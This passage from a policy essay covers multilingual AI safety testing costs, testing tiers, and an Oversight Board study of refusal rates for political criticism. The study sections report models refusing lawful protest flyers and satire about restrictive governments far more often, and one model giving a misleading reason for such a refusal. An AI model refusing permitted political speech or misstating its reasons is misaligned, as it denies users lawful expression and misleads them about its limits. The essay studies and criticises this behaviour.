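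A more serious objection is that strict equality could lead companies to abandon small languages, since a company that offers only English has no language gap. If Hausa earned a company $50,000 a year and meeting the margin cost $200,000, dropping Hausa would be the cheapest way to comply. Companies do sometimes avoid strict markets, as Meta did when it excluded the EU from its licence for some Llama 3.2 models.

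One answer is to ask for less in some languages at first. The Frontier Model Forum suggests three tiers for testing dangerous abilities:

- full coverage of high-priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, presence of likely attackers, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources
- basic coverage of additional languages
- a "minimum safety floor" and targeted research for low-resource languages

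These criteria can conflict. Hausa has tens of millions of speakers, which favours the first tier, but little digital text, which favours the third. The Forum doesn't say how to weigh the criteria or what failure rate the floor would allow. Its members are the companies that would have to meet the floor, so someone else should probably help set that rate.

The Forum gives no budget either, but we can make a rough estimate. If the true failure rate in a language is 1%, a tester needs about 1,000 harmful requests to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 2%. Grading the answers at two minutes each takes about 33 hours. Grading 100 languages on one channel would take about 3,300 hours and cost $165,000 at $50 an hour, which a large provider could easily afford.

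Writing good test requests would probably cost more. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons requires native speakers who understand the biology, and some languages may have very few of them. Export controls may also restrict who can see the questions.

It seems fair for providers to pay for testing their own products. The United Nations expects companies to budget for addressing the harms they find. But no company has much reason to pay alone for shared test questions that every company can use. The Frontier Model Forum sees publicly funded AI safety institutes as natural partners, since they can bring together native-speaking experts and provide secure computers. Sabadin and colleagues want funders to pay for native-speaker data on scams, coercion and grooming, and for test sets that no single vendor controls.

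A country whose languages lack digital text may also lack a well-funded institute, so relying on national institutes could leave those languages untested. Providers or richer governments would then have to pay for at least the third tier.

### How uniform rules could spread speech limits

If a company applies one government's speech restrictions to everyone for consistency, people elsewhere lose speech that their own laws protect. In July 2026, the Oversight Board published evidence that AI models already reflect such restrictions outside the countries that impose them, though this may not have been any company's decision.

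The Board tested ten models from six companies, including Meta, which funds the Board through an independent trust. It chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, it picked four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole.

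For each target, the researchers requested a critical protest flyer, a satirical limerick, three yes-or-no opinions and two pieces of writing about violence. They made each of these seven requests five times and received 13,524 responses. They worked in English in March 2026, from an internet address in Australia, using Google's and Microsoft's clouds with the filters off. The results therefore show the models' own behavior rather than what users of a finished app would see.

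For flyers and limericks, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The gap varied greatly between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
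| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Other requests showed no such gap. The models refused 41% of opinion requests about each group, and 94% and 92% of requests involving violence. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusing a flyer or limerick were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places. This estimate is uncertain because the study covered only ten places, and the plausible range runs from 2.8 to 27.

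The Board couldn't determine the cause, which might be patterns in the training data, later safety training, deliberate restrictions or a mixture. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places although it protects free speech, so local law can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps some models treat anything connected with China as sensitive.

Models' own explanations of their restrictions don't help users much and can mislead them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to make a flyer about Saudi Arabia's crown prince, saying it couldn't criticise him "or any other specific political leader", but it made all five flyers about Donald Trump.

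Some refusals cited the user's safety, and a warning about protest flyers could protect someone in Riyadh. But a person in Brisbane can lawfully protest against the Saudi government, and a refusal doesn't make them any safer. A model could explain the danger and still write the flyer.

Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the study, argues in *An Export We Don't Want* that the models tested reflect repressive countries' speech limits and so restrict everyone's expression. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, the free-speech scholar Calvert (2026) also considers this a real international problem.

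Language can spread a government's influence too. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a separate study, published in *Nature* in May, in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China isn't generally considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on the definition of democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had intentionally tried to influence chatbots, but a Chinese speaker in Vancouver may still get an answer shaped by text that the Chinese government has censored.

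These findings are a strong objection to applying every country's restrictions everywhere, but not to a shared minimum standard against serious harm. However, a government may describe a ban on insulting the king as a safeguard. The Oversight Board distinguishes such bans from protections against serious harm using international human rights law, under which states may not punish people merely for criticising the authorities. This test works well for flyers criticising a king but is less decisive for Holocaust denial, which Germany bans and the United States permits.

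When a company obeys a restrictive law, the Board considers geoblocking less harmful than a worldwide restriction, because people elsewhere keep access. Geoblocking was a weakness in X's response to sexual images made with Grok, but it limits the damage when a government wants to suppress lawful speech.

### Different duties for different harms

No single duty suits every harm, mainly because a weak safeguard doesn't always hurt the person using it.

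Every language, region and channel should have strict minimum safeguards against help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people, because the victims could be anywhere. The provider should carry most of this duty, since it knows the model best and chooses where to release it. Exceptions should depend on vetting the user. Publishing every gap right away would be unwise, because a list of the weakest languages would help attackers. The provider could instead tell regulators and hosts at once and publish the details after fixing the problem.

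Sexual images of real people harm someone other than the user, often in another country, which is the strongest argument for applying the same safeguard everywhere. Disclosure does very little for the person pictured, who never chose the service and wouldn't have read its terms. A worldwide block also stops images whose subjects have agreed to them. A company could allow those if it could reliably check consent, but until then the block seems justified despite this drawback.

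With self-harm, the person at risk is usually the user. Safeguards should produce similar results everywhere, but identical safeguards, such as the same helpline number in every country, can be useless. The minimum standard should limit both dangerous answers and bare refusals, since a person in crisis who gets only "I can't help with that" has also received poor care. The provider would have to make the model recognise distress in Hausa, including when it is expressed indirectly, while the deployer would supply local contacts.

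For political speech, the main danger is refusal, so providers should at least limit how often a model declines requests for lawful criticism, whichever government is the target. If a country's law requires a company to withhold an answer, the company should do so only there and tell the user which law applies. The United Nations asks companies caught between local law and human rights to respect those rights as far as they can and to be able to show their efforts. If a government also forbids the company to tell users what it has withheld, the company has to choose between silent censorship and leaving the country, which would take the assistant away from everyone there.
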